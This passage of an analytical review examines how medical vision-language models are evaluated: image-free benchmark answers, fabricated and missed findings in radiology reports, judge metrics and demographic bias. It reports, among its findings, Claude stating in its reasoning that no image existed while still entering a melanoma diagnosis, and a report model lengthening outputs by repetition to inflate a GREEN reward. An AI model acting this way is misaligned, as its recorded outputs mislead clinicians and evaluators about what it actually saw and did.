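| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the criticism of the benchmarks still holds after the correction, because their text-only scores are more than halfway from guessing to their full scores. Gemini 3 Pro depended much more on the images. Its counts contradict the claim about every pairing, since images added 36.7 points to its 32.1% accuracy on MicroVQA and 39.9 points to its 37.9% accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM. The researchers may have taken the counts from a separate run.

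Even the corrected share measures only what a model can do with text alone. A model might examine every image carefully and reach the same answers the text would have suggested. MedXpertQA-MM also includes questions about treatment, and a doctor could answer some of its questions from the written case alone.

Commentators drew different conclusions from the study. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called it "damning" in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026) blames the design of the benchmarks and rejects the idea, popular on social media, that models bypass images completely. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

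The benchmark explanation fits later data well. Ahmed and colleagues assembled questions from ten domains, including chest radiographs, pathology and scanned documents. At least one of five commercial models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. But the gain in accuracy from images ranged from 1 percentage point in one domain to 77 in another, so a single average is a poor guide to how much models use images in a particular field.

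### Beating radiologists without an image

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer a benchmark's questions from the text alone. The benchmark, ReXVQA, has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers without the X-rays. On questions held back from training, it outperformed every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

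The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers. It must have learned regularities in the questions. If the correct option were usually the most specifically worded one, for example, the model could learn to pick it, and 100,000 examples are enough to learn much subtler patterns.

This is damaging evidence against ReXVQA as a test of image reading, but it is much weaker evidence about the models that the small one beat. The radiologists presumably had no practice on thousands of the benchmark's own questions, and their lower score reflects the harder task of reading the X-rays. The result also does not show that the frontier models ignored the X-rays. To show that, the researchers would have to change the X-ray and check whether the answer changed accordingly.

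### Told to guess

Some benchmark questions can be answered from the text alone. To screen for them, designers commonly tell a model that it has no image, ask it to guess, and discard the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues found that this check misses many of them. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions twice without images, once without mentioning that the image was missing and once with a statement that it had been removed and that the model should take its best guess. On all three benchmarks they tried, the model was less accurate with the added statement. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the statement in 23 subjects, worse in five and the same in two.

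They infer that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, while one that answers as though it had an image also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. The experiment can't establish this, because it involved only one model and the added instruction also asked the model to write its reason for the answer. Whatever the explanation, leaving out the image without telling the model helps benchmark builders find more of the questions that can be answered from text alone.

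*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. The researchers labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same response with and without the image. They then trained simple classifiers to predict that label from the model's internal activity while it had the image. On VQA-RAD, a basic classifier was right 72% of the time for the Qwen model, against 50% for guessing. Comparing matched pairs of answers raised this to 96%.

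They propose that some mirages come from text habits alone, while in others the model builds an internal representation of an image that does not exist. If so, rewriting the questions would help only with the first kind. They present this as a hypothesis, and their labels are indirect, because a model that correctly answers "no pneumothorax" both with and without the film may still have used the film when it had one.

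### Deleting the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to correct existing benchmarks. Every model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then delete each question that at least one model got right and test all the models, with images, on the remaining questions.

The filter cut MicroVQA from 1,042 questions to 240 for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1, from 63.5% to 22.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 68.8% to 23.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. These drops appear to show that the models could hardly read microscope images.

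MicroVQA has five options per question, so random guessing would score 20% on average, or 48 of the 240 questions. GPT-5.1 got only 37 right. Luck would produce a shortfall that large about one time in 20. The filter is a better explanation, because it kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had failed to answer correctly without the image. If the wording of a question leads a model to a wrong option, the model will often choose that option again when it has the image. A model that ignored images and always repeated its answer would score 0% on the cleaned test, whatever it had scored before.

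The filter would also shrink a benchmark whose text gave no clues to the answers. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean would delete all of those. It also tends to keep questions with a faulty answer key, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. If 5% of MicroVQA's questions had faulty keys (again an invented figure), they could make up as much as 22% of the 240 that remain.

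MicroVQA may also be an unusually poor test of vision. Ben-Levi and colleagues used four benchmarks and judged that MicroVQA relied least on images. They also tried B-Clean's rule for labelling which answers depend on an image, but dropped it because it made their classifiers much less accurate.

Results from the other two benchmarks suggest that the models do use images. On the 514 questions left in MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.3%, GPT-5.1 41.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.1%. All three had failed all of these questions without the image, and guessing again would have answered only about a fifth correctly. On the 428 questions left in MMMU-Pro, the three scored between 67% and 73%. The MicroVQA result illustrates why Asadi and colleagues advise using B-Clean scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

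### Newer models

The models in the MIRAGE study are now a year old. In July 2026, Vohra (*Hearsay*, 2026) repeated the study's request for a diagnosis with three newer models, again stating that one image was attached. Vohra sent each model the request 100 times for each kind of image. Claude Opus 4.7 never gave a diagnosis. GPT-5.4 gave one 11% of the time for a chest X-ray and 19% for a mole. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one about 6% of the time for a chest X-ray, usually calling the X-ray normal, and 2% for a mole.

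These rates are far lower than those for Gemini 3 Pro, but Vohra also changed the response format, which may explain some of the improvement. The models had to state on a form whether an image was present, and they could leave the diagnosis blank.

The low rates also depended on how the request was worded. When it began "I am a 65-year-old white man", Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma from the absent photograph 94% of the time. Replacing "skin mole" with "skin lesion" brought this back to zero. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to that change but invented diagnoses for every patient description that Vohra tried, including sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of chest X-ray requests from 32-year-old Black men and women. Melanoma and sarcoidosis are more common in those groups, so the answers may reflect actual disease rates as well as stereotypes, but neither would justify a diagnosis from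 a missing image.

In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma responses, Claude wrote in its reasoning that there was no image but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. A researcher who read only the reasoning would count these responses as refusals, while a hospital's software would store the diagnosis. Checking the field for whether an image was present would not have caught the error, because Claude marked it "true" in all 100 responses.

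A model can also give an unsupported answer when it receives the wrong image, for instance because a record links to another patient's scan. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models with black images, images from the wrong field and images of the right kind that did not match the question. Before any corrective training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of these requests. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), Aya-Vision-32B received an unrelated picture with a question about opacities in front of the right kidney, and identified them as calcifications. A judge given only the response, like the one in the MIRAGE study, could not distinguish this answer from a correct reading. Ahmed and colleagues therefore gave their judge a caption of the image that the model had received.

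A model may also answer when an image is present but too degraded to be useful. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) added noise or blur to images that MedGemma had read correctly, up to a level the study defines as the model's breaking threshold. At that level of noise, MedGemma still answered for 65% of retinal photographs, and more than half of those answers were wrong. With blur, it answered only 16% of the time. On skin images, it almost never declined to answer, however degraded they were.

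The most recent test comes close to measuring whether a model's answer depends on the part of the image that matters, which the mirage score could not settle. Gurram (2026) used software to paint over lesions in colonoscopy pictures, X-rays, ultrasound images and brain and body scans for *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*. For comparison, he painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the lesion visible. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, still reported 41–62% of the erased lesions.

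The models' answers partly followed the image. Depending on the model, they declined to report the lesion 27 to 47 percentage points more often when Gurram had erased it than when he had erased the other patch. Some of the findings they seemed to invent may also have been reasonable readings, because two trainee physicians who did not know which images he had edited still saw a finding in 55% of their readings of the images with erased lesions. The erasures were most convincing in colonoscopy images, where the nine models still reported about 45% of the erased polyps.

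## Measuring fabricated and missed findings

Gurram had two trainee physicians look at the edited images, but having doctors check thousands of reports is too expensive for most studies. Most use software to compare the model's draft with a radiologist's report. The software doesn't use the image, so its score measures only how closely the two texts agree.

The main scores can give very different marks to the same draft. Suppose the radiologist's report on the 70-year-old, which serves as the reference, reads:

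*Small left pleural effusion. Mildly enlarged heart. Right upper lobe nodule. Healed rib fracture.*

The model's draft is a shortened version of the earlier one:

*Small left pleural effusion. Severely enlarged heart. Left upper lobe nodule. Small right pneumothorax.*

Its four errors are the heart's severity, the nodule's side, the invented pneumothorax and the missing fracture.

### Comparing labels

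The simplest method runs CheXpert, or its successor CheXbert, on both reports and compares the conditions it finds. TP is the number of conditions in both reports, FP the number only in the draft, and FN the number only in the reference:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Both reports contain an effusion, an enlarged heart and a lung lesion. The draft adds a pneumothorax and omits the fracture, so its F1 is 6/8, or 0.75. Placing the nodule in the correct lung wouldn't change the score, because the labels don't record the side.

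Researchers combine these counts over many reports in different ways. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* distinguishes F1-14, which covers all 14 CheXpert categories, from F1-5, which covers five common ones. A micro average pools the counts, so common findings dominate it, while a macro average gives every finding equal weight. If a model has an F1 of 0.8 for effusion and 0.2 for pneumothorax, its macro average is 0.5, but its micro average will be close to 0.8 if effusions are much more common. Two papers can therefore report different "CheXpert F1" scores for the same model.

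The labelling software may also be less reliable on reports from another hospital. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* found that CheXbert's performance varied on the study's own data, so it reports scores from both CheXbert and a second labeller built for the study.

### Comparing words and relations

*RadGraph* (2021) introduced a way to compare more of the text. Its software marks the clinical words in a report, called entities, and the relations between them. In "right upper lobe nodule", the entities are the four words, and the relations are that "right" and "upper" describe the lobe and that the nodule is located in it. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains how this becomes a score. An entity matches if both reports contain the same word with the same type, and a relation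 matches if its type and both of its entities do. Then

RadGraph F1 = (F1 for entities + F1 for relations) / 2

Each of the two example reports has 14 entities and 10 relations when marked up by hand. Ten entities and six relations match, which gives (0.71 + 0.60)/2, or 0.66. One of the ten entity matches is accidental, because the "right" that describes the invented pneumothorax matches the "right" that describes the nodule in the reference.

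The score also penalizes harmless rewording. A draft identical to the reference, except for "mild cardiomegaly" in place of "mildly enlarged heart", would score 0.83. Partly for this reason, published systems typically score only 0.15 to 0.49, according to *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*. Even a perfect report can score well below 1, mostly because the same finding can be worded in many ways. The paper also argues that mistakes by the RadGraph software lower a perfect report's score, but they wouldn't lower the score of a word-for-word copy, because the software would make the same mistakes on both texts.

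### Predicting a radiologist's error count

RadCliQ combines several scores to predict how many errors a radiologist would find. An early version used two, RadGraph F1 and BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences:

predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559b − 0.526r

Here b and r are the BLEU and RadGraph scores, measured in standard deviations above the average. The formula predicts 1.6 errors for a draft with average scores on both, and 0.6 for a draft one standard deviation better on both. The later version adds BERTScore and a comparison of CheXbert labels. Neither version shows which errors the draft contains.

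RadCliQ's developers chose its coefficients to fit the error counts that six radiologists gave 200 reports. Those counts, published as ReXVal, later became the standard test for new scores, so RadCliQ has an unfair advantage on it.

### Language models as judges

A language model can recognize that "mild cardiomegaly" and "mildly enlarged heart" mean the same thing. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and trained a smaller model to imitate it. The judge counts matched findings and six kinds of error: invented findings, missing findings, wrong location, wrong severity, invented comparisons with earlier films and omitted ones. It also decides whether each error is clinically significant. The score is

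GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

In the example, the effusion matches. If the judge treats the healed fracture as insignificant and the other three errors as significant, the draft scores 1/4, or 0.25. A judge that also counted the heart and the nodule as matches, because both reports mention them, would score it 3/6, or 0.5.

Repeating a finding can raise this ratio. If the judge counted every mention, stating the effusion three times would also bring the score to 0.5. When developers used GREEN as a training reward for a report-writing model, its reports became up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

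Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, weight each abnormal finding by its importance, taking the patient's age and the reason for the scan into account. An urgent finding has a weight of 1, an actionable but not urgent one 0.5, one that needs no action 0.25, and an expected or benign one 0. A matched finding of weight w earns the credit w²/(w + a), where a is 0.5 for each significant mistake in its details. If C is the total credit, F the weight of the invented findings and W the weight of everything abnormal in the reference, then

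CRIMSON = (C − F) / W, if C is at least F

CRIMSON = −(F − C) / (1 + F − C), if F is larger

When the reference is abnormal, a report of a normal chest scores 0. Suppose the judge gives the effusion and the nodule a weight of 0.5 each, the heart 0.25, the old fracture 0 and the pneumothorax 1. The credits are 0.5 for the effusion, 0.25 for the misplaced nodule and 0.08 for the heart. The draft then scores −0.14, which is worse than a report with no findings. If the judge rates the small pneumothorax as actionable but not urgent, the score rises to 0.27, so whether the draft appears useful depends on this one judgement about urgency.

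*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) returns to a plain count of errors but divides the work into steps. A language model lists the findings in each report, then pairs them in a second request. Fixed rules and the model together grade the differences. The method stores each error with the pair of findings that produced it, so a radiologist can check it. RadMatch would probably count four errors in the example, three of them significant.

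### Agreement with radiologists

The usual test of a score is whether it ranks drafts in the same order as radiologists. Kendall's τ measures this agreement as the share of pairs of drafts that the score and the radiologists put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.6 means they agree on 80% of pairs.

The table shows results on ReXVal. Ostmeier and colleagues calculated the figures in the column for all errors, except RadMatch's, which comes from its developers. The last column comes from Baharoon and colleagues, who split the 200 reports into four sets of 50.

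| Score | Example draft | τ with count of all errors | τ with count of significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert or CheXbert labels | 0.75 | – | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.41 to 0.64 |
| RadCliQ | – | 0.61 | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| GREEN score | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.62 to 0.70 |
| GREEN, errors only | 4 errors | 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| CRIMSON score | −0.14 | – | 0.61 to 0.71 |
| CRIMSON, weighted errors only | – | – | 0.77 to 0.80 |
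| RadMatch | 4 errors | 0.79 | – |
| Radiologists with each other | – | 0.81 | – |

RadCliQ does far worse in the last column than in the column before, while the scores around it barely change. Differences between software versions are a likely cause. The gap matters because ReXrank, a public leaderboard for report-writing models, ranks them by RadCliQ.

Plain error counts match radiologists' error counts better than ratios do. Corbière and colleagues report that RadMatch reaches 0.79 against 0.63 for GREEN, but this compares RadMatch's count with GREEN's ratio. GREEN's error count had already reached 0.79 in 2024. Corbière and colleagues also asked the same language model how many significant errors a draft contained, which worked about as well as the full RadMatch procedure on most tests, with a τ of 0.81 on ReXVal. RadMatch's advantage is that people can check its decisions.

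Agreement with an error count can also be easy to achieve. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) points out that a report with more findings offers more chances for error, so a program that only counted findings might rank reports fairly well. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) report results that support this concern in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*. On a dataset where experts had counted errors, GREEN's error count had a τ of 0.51 to 0.56, depending on the language model used as judge. On a dataset where experts had given each report a mark from 0 to 5, its τ was only 0.19 to 0.25, while the GREEN ratio reached 0.34 to 0.43. CRIMSON did poorly on both datasets, at 0.20 to 0.30, despite its good results on ReXVal.

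ReXVal is also an odd test for AI-written reports, because radiologists wrote all 200 of its candidate reports. These are reports on other patients, chosen because they resemble the reference.

Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert one to three errors of a known kind into good reports. The judges found most of the invented findings but undercounted omissions whenever there was more than one, which is the study's most worrying result for anyone interested in missed disease. On real drafts, most judges overcounted errors when experts had found fewer than six and undercounted them when experts had found more. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with experts fell from 0.45 at its low reasoning setting to 0.20 at its high one.

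The hardest judgement is whether an error is significant, and radiologists disagree about it. Corbière and colleagues had radiologists log the errors in 300 CT reports, each read by two of them. Agreement between the two readers (τ) was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant ones. When radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 other studies, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but agreed with only 75 of the 100 it had called significant. A better language model may not fix this, since GPT-6 Astra was not clearly better as a judge than open models that a hospital can run itself.

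### HalluCXR

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) measures fabricated and missed findings using a combination of labels and a language-model judge. It tested six models on 856 frontal chest radiographs from 220 patients in MIMIC-CXR. For each image, it asked each model to describe all findings, say whether a named finding was present, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the image), which produced 15,408 outputs in total. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash date from late 2025, and the other four models are older.

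Software searched each output for 12 CheXpert conditions, ignored those described as absent, and compared the rest with labels taken from the radiologist's report. An output counted as a hallucination if it had at least one fabricated or missed finding. The table shows the share of outputs that met this definition.

| Model | All outputs | Findings request | Yes/no question | Differential diagnosis |
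|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% |

The first column is the average of the other three, so it depends on the mix of requests. Requests for a differential diagnosis raise it a lot. Without them, GPT-5.1's rate would fall from 71% to 58%. A good differential includes diseases that the patient turns out not to have, and the paper describes no rule that exempts a disease from being counted as an error when it is offered only as a possibility.

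The yes/no column, by contrast, makes some models look better than they are. The correct answer was yes for 79% of the questions, so a model that always answered yes would be wrong only 21% of the time. LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini 3 Flash have the lowest error rates, but they answered yes to almost every question. Averaging each model's accuracy on present findings with its accuracy on absent findings gives 50.0% for LLaVA-NeXT and 52.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.1 has a higher error rate but scored 74.2% on this fairer measure.

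A program that ignored the image and always answered the findings request with "Normal chest" would be right about the 153 images with no positive label and omit something from the other 703, for an error rate of 82%. Four of the six models had higher error rates. That doesn't make their reports less useful than a blank one, because a report that correctly describes three findings and adds a doubtful fourth counts as a hallucination, just like one that misses everything.

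Longer outputs also have more chances to contain an error. If each statement had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 65% of ten-statement reports and 88% of twenty-statement reports would contain at least one error. In HalluCXR, outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters and those without averaged 402. Much of this difference comes from the type of request, since yes/no answers are short and less often wrong. Among yes/no answers, length did not help predict errors.

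Models most often fabricated common findings, with rates of 29.6% for lung opacity, 28.2% for pleural effusion and 24.1% for an enlarged heart. They most often omitted rarer ones, including 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces. A model that relies on how often findings occur in reports would make the same mistakes. The rates for rare findings are rough because only 18 images had a fracture and 21 had a pneumothorax.

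The models' stated confidence was a poor indicator of errors. Qwen2-VL reported 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those contained an error. Wang and Li measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.73 for Qwen2-VL, 0.41 for GPT-5.1 and 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash.

### A judge that flags nearly everything

In HalluCXR, the share of outputs containing an error rated as clinically dangerous ranged from 36.4% to 80.2% across six models. For five of them, a Gemini model assigned these ratings. It was given the labels, the radiologist's report and the output, but not the image. Wang and Li checked the Gemini model against human judgments of 210 outputs.

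| | Humans found an error | Humans found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found an error | 171 | 34 |
| Judge found no error | 1 | 4 |

The reported F1 of 0.907 comes from 2 × 171 / (2 × 171 + 34 + 1). A judge that called every output faulty would score almost as high, at 0.901, with 172 true positives and 38 false positives. F1 ignores the outputs that both sides found clean, so a judge can score well without ever calling an output clean.

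Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The judge and the humans agreed on 175 of the 210 outputs, or 83.3%. Given how often each of them found errors, they would have agreed on 80.4% by chance. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the judge gained:

κ = (0.833 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.15

Wang and Li say the low kappa is an artefact of how rare clean outputs were. Rarity does lower kappa, but it doesn't explain why the judge reported errors in 34 of the 38 outputs that humans considered clean, a false positive rate of 89%. The exact rate is uncertain with only 38 such outputs, but it is clearly high. The human verdicts came from two of the study's co-authors, both trained in clinical informatics.

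The judge's severity ratings were within one point of the human ratings for 97.1% of the sample. This is also weak evidence of reliability, because on a three-point scale a judge that always chose the middle rating would score 100%.

The severity figures also conflict with the keyword results. On normal images, the keyword software found errors of any severity in 7.6% of BiomedCLIP's outputs, while the judge found dangerous errors in 32.8%. The judge looked for more kinds of error, but overcounting probably explains part of the gap. The keyword software agreed with the human annotators much better than the judge did (κ = 0.87), so the overall rates of 61.9% to 82.3% are more trustworthy than the severity figures, though they depend on what counts as an error.

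Wang and Li also conclude that hallucinations are most severe on normal radiographs. Of the errors on normal images, 51.9% received the highest severity rating, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% on abnormal ones. The difference partly reflects the severity scale, which lists a pneumothorax invented on a normal image as an example of a dangerous error. But the share of outputs with a dangerous error, averaged over the six models, was lower for normal images (58%) than for images with a single finding (65%). Only Gemini 3 Flash had its highest share on normal images.

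### Radiologists checking the images

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models between December 2024 and March 2025, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each model was given 180 cases, divided equally between radiographs, CT and MRI, and saw only the image that best showed the disease in each case. Two board-certified radiologists at RWTH Aachen University Hospital in Germany checked the models' claims against the images. They recorded a hallucination if a model described a finding that was absent or misidentified the type of scan or the part of the body, but did not count omissions as hallucinations.

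Each model read every image twice. One prompt asked only for the most likely diagnosis. The other added the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and also asked which imaging finding had led to the diagnosis.

| | Image only | With clinical context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, all models | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Hallucination, all models | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Hallucination, Gemini 2.0 (best) | 60.0% | 43.3% |
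| Hallucination, ChatGPT-4o | 84.4% | 61.1% |

(The paper prints 83.5% for the image-only hallucination rate, but its counts, 1,026 of 1,260, give 81.4%.)

Context more than doubled the number of correct diagnoses, but the models may not have read the images any better. The radiologists noticed that the models' explanations often cited the symptoms or the patient's age and nothing in the image. A model that infers the right disease from the symptoms will probably also describe findings typical of that disease, which are more likely to be in the image. Hallucinations can therefore become less common even if the model reads images no better.

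The fabricated findings were also hard to spot from the text. With clinical context, Gemini 2.0 gave the correct diagnosis in 36% of cases, but the radiologists judged that the findings it described matched its diagnosis in 96%. A clinician who checked only whether the explanation made sense would have accepted nearly all of its answers.

The Aachen study's overall rate of 74.4% falls within HalluCXR's range, but the two studies measured different things. HalluCXR counted omissions and relied on labels, while the Aachen radiologists ignored omissions and looked at the images. Each Aachen case also contained a definite diagnosis, and the model saw a single image, whereas in practice many scans are normal and a CT has hundreds of slices. The result is good evidence that early-2025 models often invented findings when asked to name a disease, but it doesn't give the rate for routine reporting.

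### Errors in radiologists' own reports

Neither study had radiologists do the same task, so their rates lack a human baseline. Radiologists do make mistakes in finished reports. *RadCLARE* tested software that looks for errors of meaning in the text of reports, and two radiologists reviewed 1,000 finalized X-ray, CT and MRI reports for the study. The reference count was 506 errors, or about one for every two reports, although some reports may have had several. The two reviewers agreed well on where the errors were (κ = 0.77). A search for errors in the text would usually miss an abnormality that the radiologist had overlooked in the image, so the true number is probably higher.

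The human figure of one error per two reports covers mistakes that a reader can find in the text, while HalluCXR's 62% to 82% for models counts every difference from a set of labels. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that the models are only slightly worse than people.

A closer comparison would score radiologists by labels too, as Jain and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, nearly does. The report-based labels missed an enlarged heart in 101 of 500 studies, so by HalluCXR's rules at least 20% of those radiologists' summaries would contain a hallucination from this condition alone. Even radiologists would therefore have a label-based hallucination rate well above zero, and researchers need to measure that baseline before they can say how much of a model's rate comes from the model's own errors.

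### Newer report-writing models

Another useful baseline is a template describing a normal scan, which many radiologists start from and edit. In September 2026, Corbière and colleagues compared 10 chest X-ray models and 13 CT models with a fixed template that never uses the image. The template misses every significant abnormality but invents none, so a model can beat it only by correctly reporting more significant findings than it fabricates.

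On MIMIC-CXR, the template averaged 2.53 significant errors per report. Three of the ten X-ray models did better, and the best, CheXagent-2, averaged 2.08. The best models found about half of the significant findings in the reference reports. Across three chest X-ray datasets, six of 30 results were better than the template's.

CT models did much worse. In 38 of 41 results, their reports had a higher number of significant errors than the template, by up to 3.2 per report. The models clearly made some claims largely regardless of what the scan showed. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 57% of the scans whose reference mentioned it and in 49% of those whose reference did not. Merlin reported a hysterectomy in 84% of abdominal scans, and in 86% of those whose reference described a prostate.

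RadMatch treats anything missing from the reference as absent, so some of the "invented" findings may be real findings the radiologist left out. Corbière and colleagues checked how much this could matter on two of the CT datasets. Even the most favourable result would match the template only if 43% to 69% of its unsupported claims were acceptable.

Training can reduce these errors. Microsoft's UniRG-CXR was trained partly with a reward for making fewer errors, as counted by a language-model judge. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.8% of its drafts had four or more errors, compared with 32.3% for MedVersa and 43.5% for MedGemma. The same kind of judge counted the errors in this test, which favours UniRG-CXR. Four radiologists provided better evidence by comparing the drafts with the images. They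 rated UniRG-CXR higher than GPT-5, MedGemma and MedVersa and found the fewest errors in its drafts, although their agreement with each other was only moderate, at 0.54.

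## Why error rates in image reading differ between patient groups

The error rates in the last section are averages over all patients, so they can't show whether a model misses more disease in some groups than in others. Yang and colleagues (*Science Advances*, March 2025) looked for such differences in CheXzero, the matching model described at the start. CheXzero classified sick patients as healthy more often among women, young adults and Black patients, and even more often in some combinations of these groups, such as Black women.

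Several studies have found similar gaps, but the cause is disputed, and the remedy depends on it. A model may be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in one group, in which case it needs better training or better images. It may separate the two equally well in every group but give one group higher scores, so that a single threshold produces different error rates. Or the labels may be wrong more often for one group, in which case part of the measured gap may not exist.

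### The audit of CheXzero

Yang and colleagues ran CheXzero on five public collections of chest X-rays, three from the United States and one each from Spain and Vietnam. For each condition, they chose the threshold that gave the largest difference between sensitivity and false positive rate on a validation set, and applied it to all patients. They compared women with men, patients over 80 with those aged 18 to 40, white with Black patients, and white men with Black women.

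Only two of the five collections include separate readings by radiologists. One is the CheXpert test set, which has 666 images read by three radiologists. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with an AUROC of 0.94 for pleural effusion and 0.92 for lung opacity, but its gaps between patient groups were larger than theirs.

On MIMIC-CXR, the audit measured how often CheXzero gave sick patients the "No Finding" label. This rate was about 20 percentage points higher among women aged 18 to 40 than among women over 80. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, the audit covered 48 findings. The share of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between the sexes for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between the two age groups for 45.

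The direction of these gaps is fairly credible because it appears in several datasets, but their size is much less certain than the paper suggests. About 3% of CheXpert's images are of Black women. If the test set is similar, it has fewer than 20 such images, and even fewer with any given finding. Yet the paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁶ for the comparison between white men and Black women. A value that small very probably comes from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, and more resamples would make it even smaller.

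The reported confidence intervals seem too narrow for the number of images. The largest sex gap on PadChest was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a reported interval of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images showed that finding. If half of them were of women, chance alone would make the estimated gap uncertain by roughly 15 to 20 points either way.

The audit also can't separate the possible causes, because it measured every gap at a single threshold. One clue is that the groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis.

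### The 2021 study

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) first drew wide attention to the problem. The researchers trained ordinary image classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert, on a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three combined. On MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate, measured with the "No Finding" label, was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people insured by Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women.

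The NIH collection was an exception, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80. The NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying, and the collection's test set had very few healthy patients over 80.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues correctly argued that the trade-off between the two errors ruled out random noise, which would have increased both. But a model could produce the same trade-off by consistently giving one group healthier scores, even if it ranked that group's patients just as accurately.

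They also reported that the order of the groups tended to reverse on another measure, the share of patients called healthy by the model who were actually ill. This share was lower for women than for men, and lower for the young than for the old. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 young patients, 200 are ill, and the model calls 30% of those 200 healthy. Of 1,000 old patients, 800 are ill, and the model calls 15% of those 800 healthy. In both groups, it correctly calls 80% of the healthy patients healthy. An ill young patient is then twice as likely to be missed as an ill old one. But only 60 of the 700 young patients called healthy are ill (9%), compared with 120 of the 280 old ones (43%). The chance of being missed matters to a patient who is ill, while the share of "healthy" results that are wrong matters to a doctor deciding whether to trust one.

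### Race, sex and age in the image

A model that receives only an image can still treat groups differently if the image reveals the group. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that medical images can reveal race. Networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, although radiologists generally consider the task impossible. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, the disease labels at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build 0.65, so these factors did not account for the networks' performance. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was recognizable, and a ninth of the image was usually enough.

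Some of the demographic signal in medical images may come from how hospitals take them. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings affected predictions of race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasounds, but race much less accurately. The race predictions seemed to rely on known differences between the groups.

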